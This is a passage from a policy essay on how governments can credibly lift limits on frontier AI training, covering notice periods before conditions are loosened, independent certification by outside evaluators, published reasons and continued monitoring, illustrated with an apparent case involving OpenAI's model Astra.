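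A fixed condition can turn out to be wrong, so governments need a way to change it. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect, which would remove the temptation to change them for short-term gain. Two years is too long for AI, but a law could require 90 days' notice before any condition is weakened and let stricter rules apply at once. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have announced a new framework in August, but any looser terms would not have applied to Astra before November.

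Independent certification helps outsiders tell whether a government lifted a limit because its conditions were met or because it gave in. In the invented case above, suppose companies meet the conditions half of the time, and the government then lifts the limit. If the company can see that the conditions were met, its estimate that the government will give in next time stays at 30 percent. If it sees only that the limit has ended, it has to allow for the possibility that the government gave in, and its estimate rises to 36 percent. After a second unexplained exit, the estimate reaches 43 percent, which is enough to make the company stop doing safety work and wait, even though the government has never given in.

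The certifier has to finish its work before the limit ends. METR and Redwood published their findings three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training, too late for a bad result to prevent the restart. The certifier also needs the power to delay an exit, or at least to publish an objection before it happens.

Published reasons let people outside the process judge whether the decision was sound, but some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. OpenAI's tests found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and announcing it before a fix was available would have helped attackers. A government could publish its main reasons on the day it lifts a limit, give the sensitive details to certifiers, and release them publicly later. It should also have to publish reasons whenever it extends a limit. That would make it harder for a temporary limit to become permanent because nobody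 wanted to take responsibility for ending it.

Monitoring should continue after the restrictions end. It lets a government discover a mistake early and makes a first release from limits easier to accept, because the decision is less final. The 1963 treaty and the NIH guidelines both left people in place who could watch what happened next. Cost makes this difficult for AI, since a company that spends 20 percent extra on monitored work will want to cut back once the public loses interest. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI called for a California law requiring monitoring during training, which would also bind its competitors and remove some of the pressure to cut back.
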